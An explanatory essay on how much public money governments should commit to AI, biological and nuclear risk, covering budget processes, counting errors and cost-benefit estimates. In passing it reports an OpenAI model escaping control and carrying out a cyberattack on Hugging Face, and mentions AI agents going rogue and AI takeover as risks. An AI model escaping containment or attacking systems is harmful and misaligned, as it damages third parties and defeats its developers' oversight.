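# How much public money governments should commit to managing advanced technology risks

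## What the money is for and how a budget is set

Some technologies carry a small chance of very large harm. Someone could start a pandemic with an engineered virus, a nuclear weapon could go off through accident or miscalculation, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help an attacker or escape the control of the company that built it. Governments spend money to make such harms less likely or less severe. This risk spending is separate from the money spent on making the same technologies more capable. Economists and legislators disagree about how much governments should spend on reducing these risks, and their figures for AI differ greatly.

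The Stanford economist Charles Jones's estimate is at the high end. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) models the choice between consuming income and using it to lower the chance that AI wipes people out. In most of the cases he tried, the United States did best by spending at least 1% of GDP (a year's national output) on the problem every year for a decade. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). The federal office that tests advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

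The larger number is about 31,000 times the smaller, but this ratio overstates the gap because CAISI is one small office, while Jones's 1% covers everything the country might spend on AI risk, public or private. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending could not reduce it. Still, counting a few overlooked budget lines would not close a gap this large. Either the model or the budget is badly off, and finding out which requires looking at how each number was reached.

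### What counts as risk spending

The category covers research into how a technology fails, tests of particular products, monitoring for early signs of trouble, defences, and the capacity to respond once something has gone wrong. The clearest example in AI is CAISI's testing of commercial models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological weapons. In biology, the US government keeps smallpox vaccine in its Strategic National Stockpile in case a laboratory accident or a deliberate release brings back the disease, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. In nuclear technology, governments jointly fund the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that uranium and plutonium in civil plants have not been diverted to weapons.

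Whether money counts as risk spending depends on its purpose, and some budgets have more than one. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That money is for using the technology, so it is not risk spending. CAISI's budget is harder to classify. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards body inside the Department of Commerce. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office, explains a proposed increase for the centre. The stated aims include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also speeding up AI innovation and securing American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Counting the whole sum as risk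 spending would therefore overstate it.

### Putting a value on a lower risk

Suppose a million people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard. A programme that removed this risk would prevent an expected 100 deaths (1,000,000 × 1/10,000), and this estimate doesn't require knowing who would have died.

To compare those deaths with the programme's cost, a government converts them into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL). VSL is based on what people will give up for small reductions in their own risk. Despite its name, it is not a price on any particular person, and no agency would use it to decide whether to rescue a named miner. Suppose each of the million people would pay at most $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death. This amount is called their willingness to pay. Together they would pay $1 billion to avoid 100 expected deaths, or $10 million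 per death. American agencies routinely use a figure of about that size or somewhat more when they write safety rules, as Jones notes. With the same VSL, willingness to pay to remove a 1% risk of death is $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's very large totals come from this calculation.

The expected number of deaths doesn't show whether people would die separately or all at once, which matters a good deal for catastrophes. If a hazard such as a contaminated medicine strikes the million people in the example separately, about 100 of them die. If they instead face a one-in-10,000 chance that a single event kills them all, the expected number is also 100. But in that case there is a 9,999-in-10,000 chance that nobody would have died without the programme, so it will almost certainly look like a waste, and the minister who funds it will probably never be able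 to show that it saved lives.

The example also assumes that the programme removes the whole risk today. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the benefit falls to 10 expected deaths and $100 million, so the effectiveness of spending (how far risk falls for each extra unit of money) matters as much as the size of the danger. If the benefit comes later, a government reduces its value using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. Jones discounts benefits by about 1% a year. At that rate, $1 billion of safety that arrives in ten years is worth about $904 million today, and at 7% it is worth $508 million. If it arrives in fifty years, it is worth $605 million at 1% and $34 million at 7%. The costs of prevention mostly come early and the benefits late, so a higher discount rate nearly always reduces the amount worth spending.

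### Why private money falls short

Say the programme in the example costs $400 million. It is worth having, since the people it protects value it at $1 billion. But a resident would get the same $1,000 of safety whether they paid the whole bill or paid nothing and let their neighbours cover it. Economists call such a programme a public good, because one person's protection takes nothing away from anybody else's and there is no practical way to exclude those who don't pay. Left to themselves, people wait for others to pay. Jones's equations have the same structure. The chance of catastrophe depends on total spending, so any one person's contribution barely changes it.

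Companies pay for some safety work because a dangerous product loses customers and attracts lawsuits. They have less reason to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had decided how carefully to contain the model, but Hugging Face suffered the damage. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on containment, even if it estimates those losses perfectly.

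Competition makes this worse. Some AI executives and researchers have said that the industry is moving too fast, but their companies carry on. Jones described the reasoning to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A laboratory that slows down alone loses its place and gains almost no safety, because the others keep going. If it keeps racing, it can at least hope to lead the field and act carefully.

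Countries face the residents' problem on a larger scale. If the million people were spread evenly over ten countries, each country would get $100 million of benefit from a $400 million programme. None would pay for it alone, though the ten together should. A big country, however, may benefit enough to justify paying alone. Jones counts only the benefits to Americans now living, leaving out foreigners and future generations, and still gets totals far above any existing budget. If he is even roughly right, the United States has reason to spend heavily whatever other governments do. It would still spend less than is best for the world as a whole, because it would ignore the protection its spending gives other countries.

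A reasonable objection to public funding is that companies can hire outside evaluators themselves. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting this, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing, in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One answer is that companies can limit what hired evaluators see, or drop them. In car safety, by contrast, the US government runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and uses it to set standards, so buyers don't have to take the manufacturer's word. Publication is a large part of the value because one set of results serves everybody, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The public-good argument shows only that voluntary payments will be too low. A government could respond with rules or taxes that make companies cover the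 cost, and it would then need a smaller budget of its own.

### From request to money in the United States

An American agency's budget passes through several hands, and each can produce a different number. CAISI in 2026 is a good specimen. (The administration renamed it that autumn as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the budget documents use the older name.)

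The fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Long before that, NIST sends a request to the Department of Commerce, the department sends its own to the White House budget office, and the president sends Congress a combined proposal, which Congress does not have to follow. For fiscal 2027 the proposal would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million (NIST's figure for the current level, slightly above the $10 million that Congress set) to $28.0 million, while cutting NIST's total budget from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. Much of that cut comes from removing local projects that members of Congress had added, but even without counting them, NIST's budget would fall by 28%.

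Authorisation is a law that permits a programme and usually names a sum for it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, and the House science committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill named $20 million a year. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. A month later he told a hearing that the true figure would be closer to $100 million. By November, a wider AI bill he co-wrote included that sum for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Such sums are permission to fund, though news stories tend to describe them as funding, and Congress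 can later provide less, or nothing.

An appropriation is a law that provides the money. Congress is supposed to pass twelve such acts a year, and the one for Commerce, Justice and Science covers NIST. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the year it funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). CAISI's share appears in the explanatory statement that goes with the act. The statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. The act also tells agencies to follow the statement and restricts them from moving money around, so NIST has little room to add to CAISI's funding from its other work.

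When Congress hasn't passed its spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding. President Trump signed one on 2 September 2026 that lasted until 11 December, and at the end of November none of the twelve bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House suggested a further extension to 31 March, which would keep agencies at roughly last year's funding for half the fiscal year. An agency can get more during a stopgap only through a special exception, called an anomaly. The White House's list of anomalies included missile defence, wildfire suppression and, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid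 government shutdown*, the Artemis Moon programme.

All this makes the system slow to react. The $28 million request was already with Congress when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, and by June the administration had begun work on the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. An official who drew a lesson from the attack that July could apply it to that budget, but would have to persuade Congress to change a bill already under way to get money sooner.

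### The British route

The United Kingdom makes most of these decisions inside the government. Every few years the Treasury, the finance ministry, holds a spending review in which it negotiates a ceiling with each department for several years ahead. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to the financial year 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is funded within that department's ceiling. It is CAISI's counterpart, and its budget is roughly eight times as large by the Associated Press's comparison.

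In the annual Budget, which is separate from the spending review, the chancellor (the finance minister) sets taxes, revises the overall spending plans and sometimes adds money for particular programmes. Parliament then votes on each department's spending every year, but the House of Commons cannot raise a sum above what ministers ask for and almost never refuses one. Multi-year spending plans allow a testing body to offer specialists contracts that run for years, but a department that asked for too little may have to wait for the next review or compete for whatever the Treasury holds in reserve.

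### The order of the decision

Neither country's procedure requires anyone to ask what the right amount would be. Officials mostly start from last year's figure and argue about the change. To choose the total on its merits, a government would have to work through these steps, roughly in this order.

1. Count what it already spends, which is harder than it sounds when one budget line serves two purposes.
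2. Value a reduction in risk, starting from VSL and then asking whether a catastrophe calls for something more.
3. Choose a total. This means turning the value into a share of national income, deciding what to do when nobody knows the probability, and comparing the answer with what governments pay to guard against other dangers.
4. Check what the money can buy, and how quickly a field with few trained people can spend more of it well.
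5. Correct the cost estimate for the habit that large public programmes have of costing more than their sponsors first say.
6. Decide who controls the money once the government has committed it.
7. Divide the bill among taxpayers, the companies that create the risk, and the other countries that share the protection.

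## How to count what is already spent

Governments rarely publish a single figure for what they spend on technology risk, so officials who want one have to add it up from budget lines, press releases and spending bills. For each sum, they need to know what it is for, how many years it covers, whether ministers have announced it before, whether it is cash, and whether a legislature has approved it. A mistake on any of these can double the total or more, and published accounts of the 2026 British and American budgets contain several such mistakes.

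### What the money is for

A workable test of a budget line's purpose is whether the government would still fund it if the technology were harmless. The US government would still want the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy programme behind the $5 billion pledge for AI in research, but it would have no reason to pay CAISI to check whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. Adding the $5 billion to CAISI's $10 million would wrongly put US spending on AI risk at about 500 times what the government spends through CAISI. The same mistake is possible with Canada's 2024 federal budget, which put about C$2.4 billion into AI, mostly for computing power. A safety institute received C$50 million of that, or 2%.

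Some budget lines mix risk management with other aims. The British government runs a procurement scheme that buys technology from young AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the scheme covers health and care as well as AI security, assurance and safe adoption, but gives no split between them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, but much of its work has nothing to do with AI. A Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would give it $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Export controls may keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states, but they also protect an American commercial and military lead. Counting the whole bureau would multiply the American total by more than 40. The sensible course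 is to list mixed lines separately and give the total with and without them.

It also matters which technology's harms the money reduces. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, including pathogens that no AI system helped to make, so its funding counts as spending on biological risk despite the lab's name. The government's new cyber defence programmes guard against human attackers as well as automated ones. Comparing current budgets with Jones's estimate, which concerns human extinction from AI, requires the narrower figure for AI risk alone.

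### How many years it covers

A spending total is hard to interpret without knowing how many years it covers. In June 2025 the British spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money is part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, which runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, as Highways Magazine reported. Over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year. AISI's budget is usually given as about £66 million a year, and the gap is small enough that it could come from rounding, uneven spending across the years or money from outside the settlement. The same review fixed day-to-day budgets for three years, and dividing by three would give £80 million a year. That is probably too high, because the government classes most research as investment, and the review set investment budgets for four years.

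Yearly averages can also mislead. A laboratory costs most while it is being built and equipped, so the average overstates its later budget. Inflation also reduces what a fixed sum can buy. At 2% a year, the last £60 million of a four-year settlement paid in equal yearly amounts buys about 6% less than the first.

The chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget on 28 October 2026 that added several security programmes. HM Treasury's release, published ahead of the speech, gave a period for some of the smaller items, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute that studies AI's economic effects, but not for the security sums. Annual spending on the security programmes can therefore only be estimated as a range. If the money has to fit within the existing plans, it can be spread over three full financial years as investment, from 2027–28 to 2029–30, or two as day-to-day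 spending. The table gives both estimates.

| Security line in the October 2026 Budget | Sum announced | Per year over two years | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, additional money | £120m | £60m | £40m |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £83m | £55m |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | £35m | £23m |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | £30m | £20m |
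| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | £20m | £13m |
| Total | £455m | £228m | £152m |

On these assumptions, AISI's budget would rise from about £66 million a year to between £106 million and £126 million. The Biosecurity Initiative consists of £100 million for the laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and for drugs and vaccines against priority pathogens. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weak points in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend against attacks. The National Agentic Security Unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Only AISI and this unit, which together account for £160 million, deal directly with the behaviour of AI systems. The other £295 million mostly pays for defence against biological and cyber threats.

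### Whether ministers have announced it before

Governments often announce the same money more than once, and each announcement tends to produce new headlines. The clearest recent British example is the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in domestic AI companies. Ministers allocated it up to £500 million in the June 2025 spending review. The annual report of DSIT, the department that houses both the unit and AISI, records that DSIT set up the unit in November 2025 with the same backing. On 17 March 2026 the government presented "a £500 million sovereign AI unit" to the House of Commons in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026). *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026), a Press Association article on the chancellor's appearance that day, reported that she had announced a £500 million commitment to AI start-ups.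 A researcher adding up headlines could easily have counted the same £500 million twice and recorded £1 billion. The unit is capability spending, but the same mistake could happen with a safety budget.

The October Budget did contain new money for the unit, which can be identified by the word "additional". HM Treasury also used that word for AISI's £120 million, so the total is most naturally read as £360 million, including the 2025 settlement. An initiative can also be older than its funding. The National Cyber Security Centre first announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), and the £60 million followed in October. For quantum computing, by contrast, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, judged in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that the Budget repackaged existing money.

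Money can also appear twice on the same day, when a document lists a total beside its parts. AISI's £240 million is part of the £2 billion AI plan, the £100 million laboratory is part of the £165 million initiative, and a £25 million fund for cyber security companies is part of the £60 million Cyber Shield. Larger overlaps occur between organisations. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but according to a government release reposted by UKPOL, this includes work the funder does on behalf of a government department. Adding the £1.6 billion to the department's own £2 billion would risk counting some projects twice. Counting each sum once, at the body that finally spends it, avoids this.

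Small gaps between announced and budgeted spending often have a routine cause. A departmental spending memorandum on the UK Parliament site lists £40.5 million for a programme that ministers had announced at £42 million. The difference comes from the Barnett formula, the rule that gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland a share of changes in spending on matters they run themselves. An announcement may include that share, while the department's budget leaves it out. Here the gap was under 4%, so it should not delay a count.

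### Whether it is cash

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits, which let it use their models for free. This in-kind contribution comes from companies, so it isn't public spending. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* confuses company credits with public spending in its opening summary, which gives the government's investment in the laboratory as £200 million. The body of the article correctly lists £100 million in public money and £200 million in company credits. The summary also puts the combined budget of the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre at £160 million, but it is £130 million.

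Credits are hard to value even when they are listed separately from cash. The £200 million presumably reflects what the companies charge customers, and providing the service may cost them much less. The credits' value to the laboratory depends mainly on what it would otherwise have bought. If its scientists would have bought £20 million of model access, the credits save the public £20 million, and the rest are worth whatever use the scientists can find for them. The figure is also "up to" £200 million, so the companies could provide far less, or nothing. Whether companies should contribute in this way is a separate question about who should pay. The laboratory's public funding is £100 million.

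### Why the British totals differ

The competing totals for the Budget's AI package are fairly easy to reconcile. ITPro reported more than £600 million, and techUK later reported more than £700 million. The priced items add up to £621 million in HM Treasury's release and £701 million in techUK's list. Of the £80 million difference, £60 million is for an AI Pathfinder Fund that the release did not mention, and £20 million comes from different figures for the procurement scheme, which HM Treasury put at £60 million and techUK at £80 million. The higher figure fits the Budget itself, which gave the Sovereign AI Unit £140 million according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury had priced the unit's investment fund at £60 million, which leaves £80 million for procurement.

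Neither total measures risk spending. For security alone, techUK counted more than £415 million, made up of the biosecurity, AISI, Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre money. It left out the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security found in the Budget. Adding that gives the £455 million in the table above. Professional Security also reported £154 million "to strengthen cyber defences". This most likely includes the £60 million and £70 million lines plus £24 million for other work, perhaps the new cyber security centre in Manchester, for which HM Treasury gave no figure. In that case the security total is £479 million. If the £154 million were wholly separate, the total would be £609 million, but then the cyber money would be more than double what techUK, the industry's trade body, counted.

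Readers may see the same announcement valued at £415 million, £455 million, £479 million, £600 million or £700 million. The best-supported figure for spending on technology risk of all kinds is £455 million. This is the amount allocated, and the amount actually spent will appear later in the relevant departments' accounts.

### Whether a legislature has approved it

In the United States, the largest errors come from treating proposed funding as enacted funding. By the end of 2026, at least five annual figures for CAISI were in circulation, and only the smallest had been enacted.

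| Yearly figure for CAISI | Where it comes from | Standing on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending act | In force, extended by the stopgap |
| $11.0m | NIST's own figure for the centre's current level | An agency estimate |
| $20m | H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law | Through committee; would only permit funding |
| $28.0m | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | A proposal |
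| $100m | Obernolte's estimate of the need, later in his wider AI bill | A proposal; would only permit funding |

The $10 million is part of the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. The rest pays for other AI work, some of which probably helps make systems safer. A generous count of NIST's risk spending would therefore be $55 million, and a strict one would be $10 million or less, since CAISI also aims to promote American industry.

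H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported, or $120 million in total. The bill would permit this spending but not provide the money, and the sum would be CAISI's total budget for six years. The £120 million for AISI is an addition to an existing budget over perhaps two or three years. A headline that put the two totals side by side could therefore make the offices look more evenly matched than they are.

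Obernolte defended his $100 million figure by arguing that $20 million was too little for all the duties his own bill would give the centre. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, also wanted a higher figure, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and named recruitment as the main difficulty. None of them published a costed list of staff, computers and tests that adds up to $100 million. It is best to treat the figure as an informed politician's estimate of the need and leave it out of any count of spending.

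Presidential requests deserve similar caution, because Congress often ignores them. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked to cut the National Science Foundation by about 57%, but MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that Congress settled on a cut of nearly 4%. The White House requested $18.8 billion for NASA and Congress approved $24.4 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). In both cases Congress kept spending close to the previous year's level. If it does so again, CAISI will get much less than the $28 million the president requested.

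The nearest thing to a congressional answer for fiscal 2027 came on 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five draft spending bills. One of them, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), covers NIST. Its cover describes it as a draft for the committee and its staff "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. Committee leaders sometimes post drafts when they can't hold a markup, as Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, did with all twelve bills in July 2022. In September 2026, the law firm Steptoe predicted in *The Topline* (2026) that the current chair, Susan Collins, might do the same, because a Republican senator's long absence was preventing committee votes and the parties disagreed about overall spending.

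The committee Republicans' summary of the draft lists $1.1 billion for NIST, which is above the president's $854 million and well below the current $1,847.1 million. The $1.1 billion may leave out local projects. The summary lists no amount for CAISI. The committee also published an explanatory statement with the draft, but the statement has no force until Congress passes a bill that adopts it. Any figure for CAISI in either document therefore counts as a proposal.

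By 3 December Congress had enacted no funding for fiscal 2027 beyond the stopgap, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none. Republicans were due to lose control of both chambers on 3 January, and CBS News reported that another temporary extension at current levels looked inevitable. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, wanted it to last only until February, rather than until the White House's date of 31 March.

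A stopgap at last year's rate gives CAISI roughly $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, and an extension to 31 March would bring the total to about $5 million. Congress also passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal 2025 and ran the government on a year-long stopgap. CAISI's funding has therefore stayed at $10 million a year for three years partly because Congress did not decide on an amount, so the level funding is weak evidence that members reviewed the work and thought $10 million was enough.

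### The count across countries

Other governments publish less data, and it is harder to compare. The table lists official sums in national currencies and gives a yearly figure only where the period is clear. The last two rows cover older dangers, to give a sense of scale.

| Programme | Official sum | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240m, plus £120m from October 2026 | Four years from 2026–27; none given for the addition | About £66m before the addition |
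| US CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5m at its creation in 2024 | Start-up funding | Not comparable |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024–25 | C$10m |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m, announced in 2025 | Start-up funding | Not comparable |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No separate sum | Inside its host agency's budget | Not available |
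| Biosecurity: US Strategic National Stockpile | $980m | Fiscal 2024 | $980m |
| Nuclear security: US nuclear non-proliferation programmes | About $2.6bn | Fiscal 2024 | About $2.6bn |

The European line is the hardest to interpret. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of large models and also helps to promote European AI, so it counts as mixed under the test of purpose. The start-up money does not cover the many staff who are ordinary Commission officials paid from the general administrative budget. Japan's institute works inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, with the involvement of several ministries, so an outsider cannot read its cost from one budget line either. An empty cell in the table means that nobody has separated out the cost, not that the cost is zero.

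Gaps like these, along with the omissions on the American side, mean that the table understates what governments spend on AI risk. Defence and intelligence agencies also study what advanced models can do, and much of their spending is secret. Even so, only a very large hidden budget would change the general picture. The United States spent about 98 times as much on its emergency medical stockpile in 2024 as it gives CAISI in a year, and about 260 times as much on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Britain's £455 million, if spread over three years, is about 0.005% of national income a year, and roughly two-thirds of it goes on biological and cyber defence.

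## How to value a reduction in risk

A bigger budget is worth having only if the safety it buys is worth more than the money, so comparing CAISI's $10 million with a $980 million medical stockpile doesn't prove that CAISI's budget is too small. Governments use cost-benefit analysis to check whether crash barriers and air pollution limits are worth the money, and the same arithmetic works for a pandemic or an AI disaster. The results are very large, and they depend on a few choices that economists and officials dispute.

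### The test

The formula for a programme that saves lives has three parts:

benefit = number of people × reduction in each person's chance of death × VSL

The programme passes if the benefit is larger than the cost. Suppose a programme lowers every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. With 330 million people and a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is

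330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

The programme prevents an expected 330,000 deaths and would be worth funding at any cost up to about 10% of annual GDP.

Break-even analysis calculates how much a programme must reduce risk to justify its cost, which helps when nobody knows how much it will achieve. Each $1 billion must cut every American's chance of death by about one in 3.3 million. CAISI's $10 million must prevent one expected death a year. It is easy to believe that an office that checks whether AI models can help someone build a weapon does this, but that only justifies the $10 million. To justify $100 million, the additional $90 million would have to prevent nine more expected deaths a year. Each addition to a budget therefore needs its own test, because a programme can be worth its total cost even if the last few million dollars are not.

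### A worked case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied this test to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They counted only global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. No such event has ever happened, so they had no historical frequency to use and relied mainly on published estimates.

Shulman and Thornley relied mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates risks over the next hundred years. They used his 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people would kill at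 least five-ninths of them, which puts each American's risk of dying in one at about 1.03% per decade. Allowing for Americans who will die of other causes first lowers this to about 1%, which Shulman and Thornley estimate is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Other estimates vary. Shulman and Thornley's own figure for nuclear war is closer to 3% than 5%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI was 5%, but in an earlier survey of the field, small changes in wording changed the answers by implausibly large amounts. Ord's 10% for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system could take control without killing 5 billion people, so the figure may overstate the risk of that many deaths. But Ord also assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. If it comes much sooner,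 more of the century's risk falls in the next ten years than an even spread would imply.

The chapter then prices a set of measures for the United States over a decade.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plan in the 2023 federal budget request (vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories), extended from five years to ten | $176.4bn |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network to spot new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4bn |
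| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and strengthening international inspection | Up to $10bn |
| Research on AI safety and governance | Up to $10bn |
| Total | $319.6bn |

Shulman and Thornley rounded this up to $400 billion. About 94% of the money goes to biology and about 3% to AI, because vaccines and a national monitoring network cost far more than research grants. AI nevertheless makes up more than half of the risk they started from. Even its $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, a hundred times CAISI's budget.

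They assumed that the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue for this number with a thought experiment about a huge set of possible worlds that match everything we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. No trial or historical record supports this number, though they call it a low bar and it does sound modest, since it means removing about one-eighteenth of the 1.85% risk. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter of the risk in ten years, which is a lot to expect when only $10 billion goes to the largest danger.

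Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discounted this at 7% a year, assuming that the government pays the full cost today and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. That reduced the benefit to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. Americans alive now would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if people not yet born are left out. With the 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

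Most of the difference between 1.6 and 20 comes from the assumed reduction in risk. With cautious values for everything else, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, so at 0.05 its costs would exceed its benefits.

An argument in one of the chapter's footnotes is more reliable because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, which suggests a 1% risk each year. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year (0.2% × $16 trillion), and the biological measures cost about $30 billion a year. Most of the package could therefore pay for itself by preventing ordinary pandemics alone, if it stops a fifth of them. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, but they offer no evidence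 from past programmes.

The AI spending has no such record, but a much smaller effect would justify it. On the same cautious values, $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 over the decade. Ord's estimate for AI is about 1% per decade, so the research would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the spending would break even by removing about 1.5% of the smaller risk.

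### Future generations and public budgets

All of these sums leave out people who might live centuries from now. Longtermists, who care especially about how humanity's long-term future goes, think this omits the most important part. Their best-known argument is that an enormous number of people could exist in the future, their lives would probably be good, and more good lives are better than fewer, so extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss. In the formula, the value of these future lives far exceeds everything else. If a government counted 10 trillion future people at $10 million each, without discounting, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction would be worth $100 trillion, more than three years of American GDP.

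Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use this argument. Many citizens reject its premise, and accepting it would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that followed the argument might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also think imposing the policy on them would be wrong.

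Shulman and Thornley would account for future generations by counting what citizens are actually willing to pay to help them. People will pay something to protect wilderness they'll never visit or to help strangers, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. Their case for counting it follows the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who point to American precedents. When the Justice Department wrote rules on wheelchair access, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each. For catastrophes, the money would fund measures that do little for people alive today, mainly refuges where survivors could shelter and later rebuild. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, these measures would have an annual budget of $1.65 billion.

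The $5 is an illustration, and no survey in the chapter measured it. The nearest evidence is about opinions: when researchers asked people to think about long-term consequences, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that leaves some survivors, rose from 23% to 50%. This is weak evidence that people would pay, because they could agree with the statement without spending any money.

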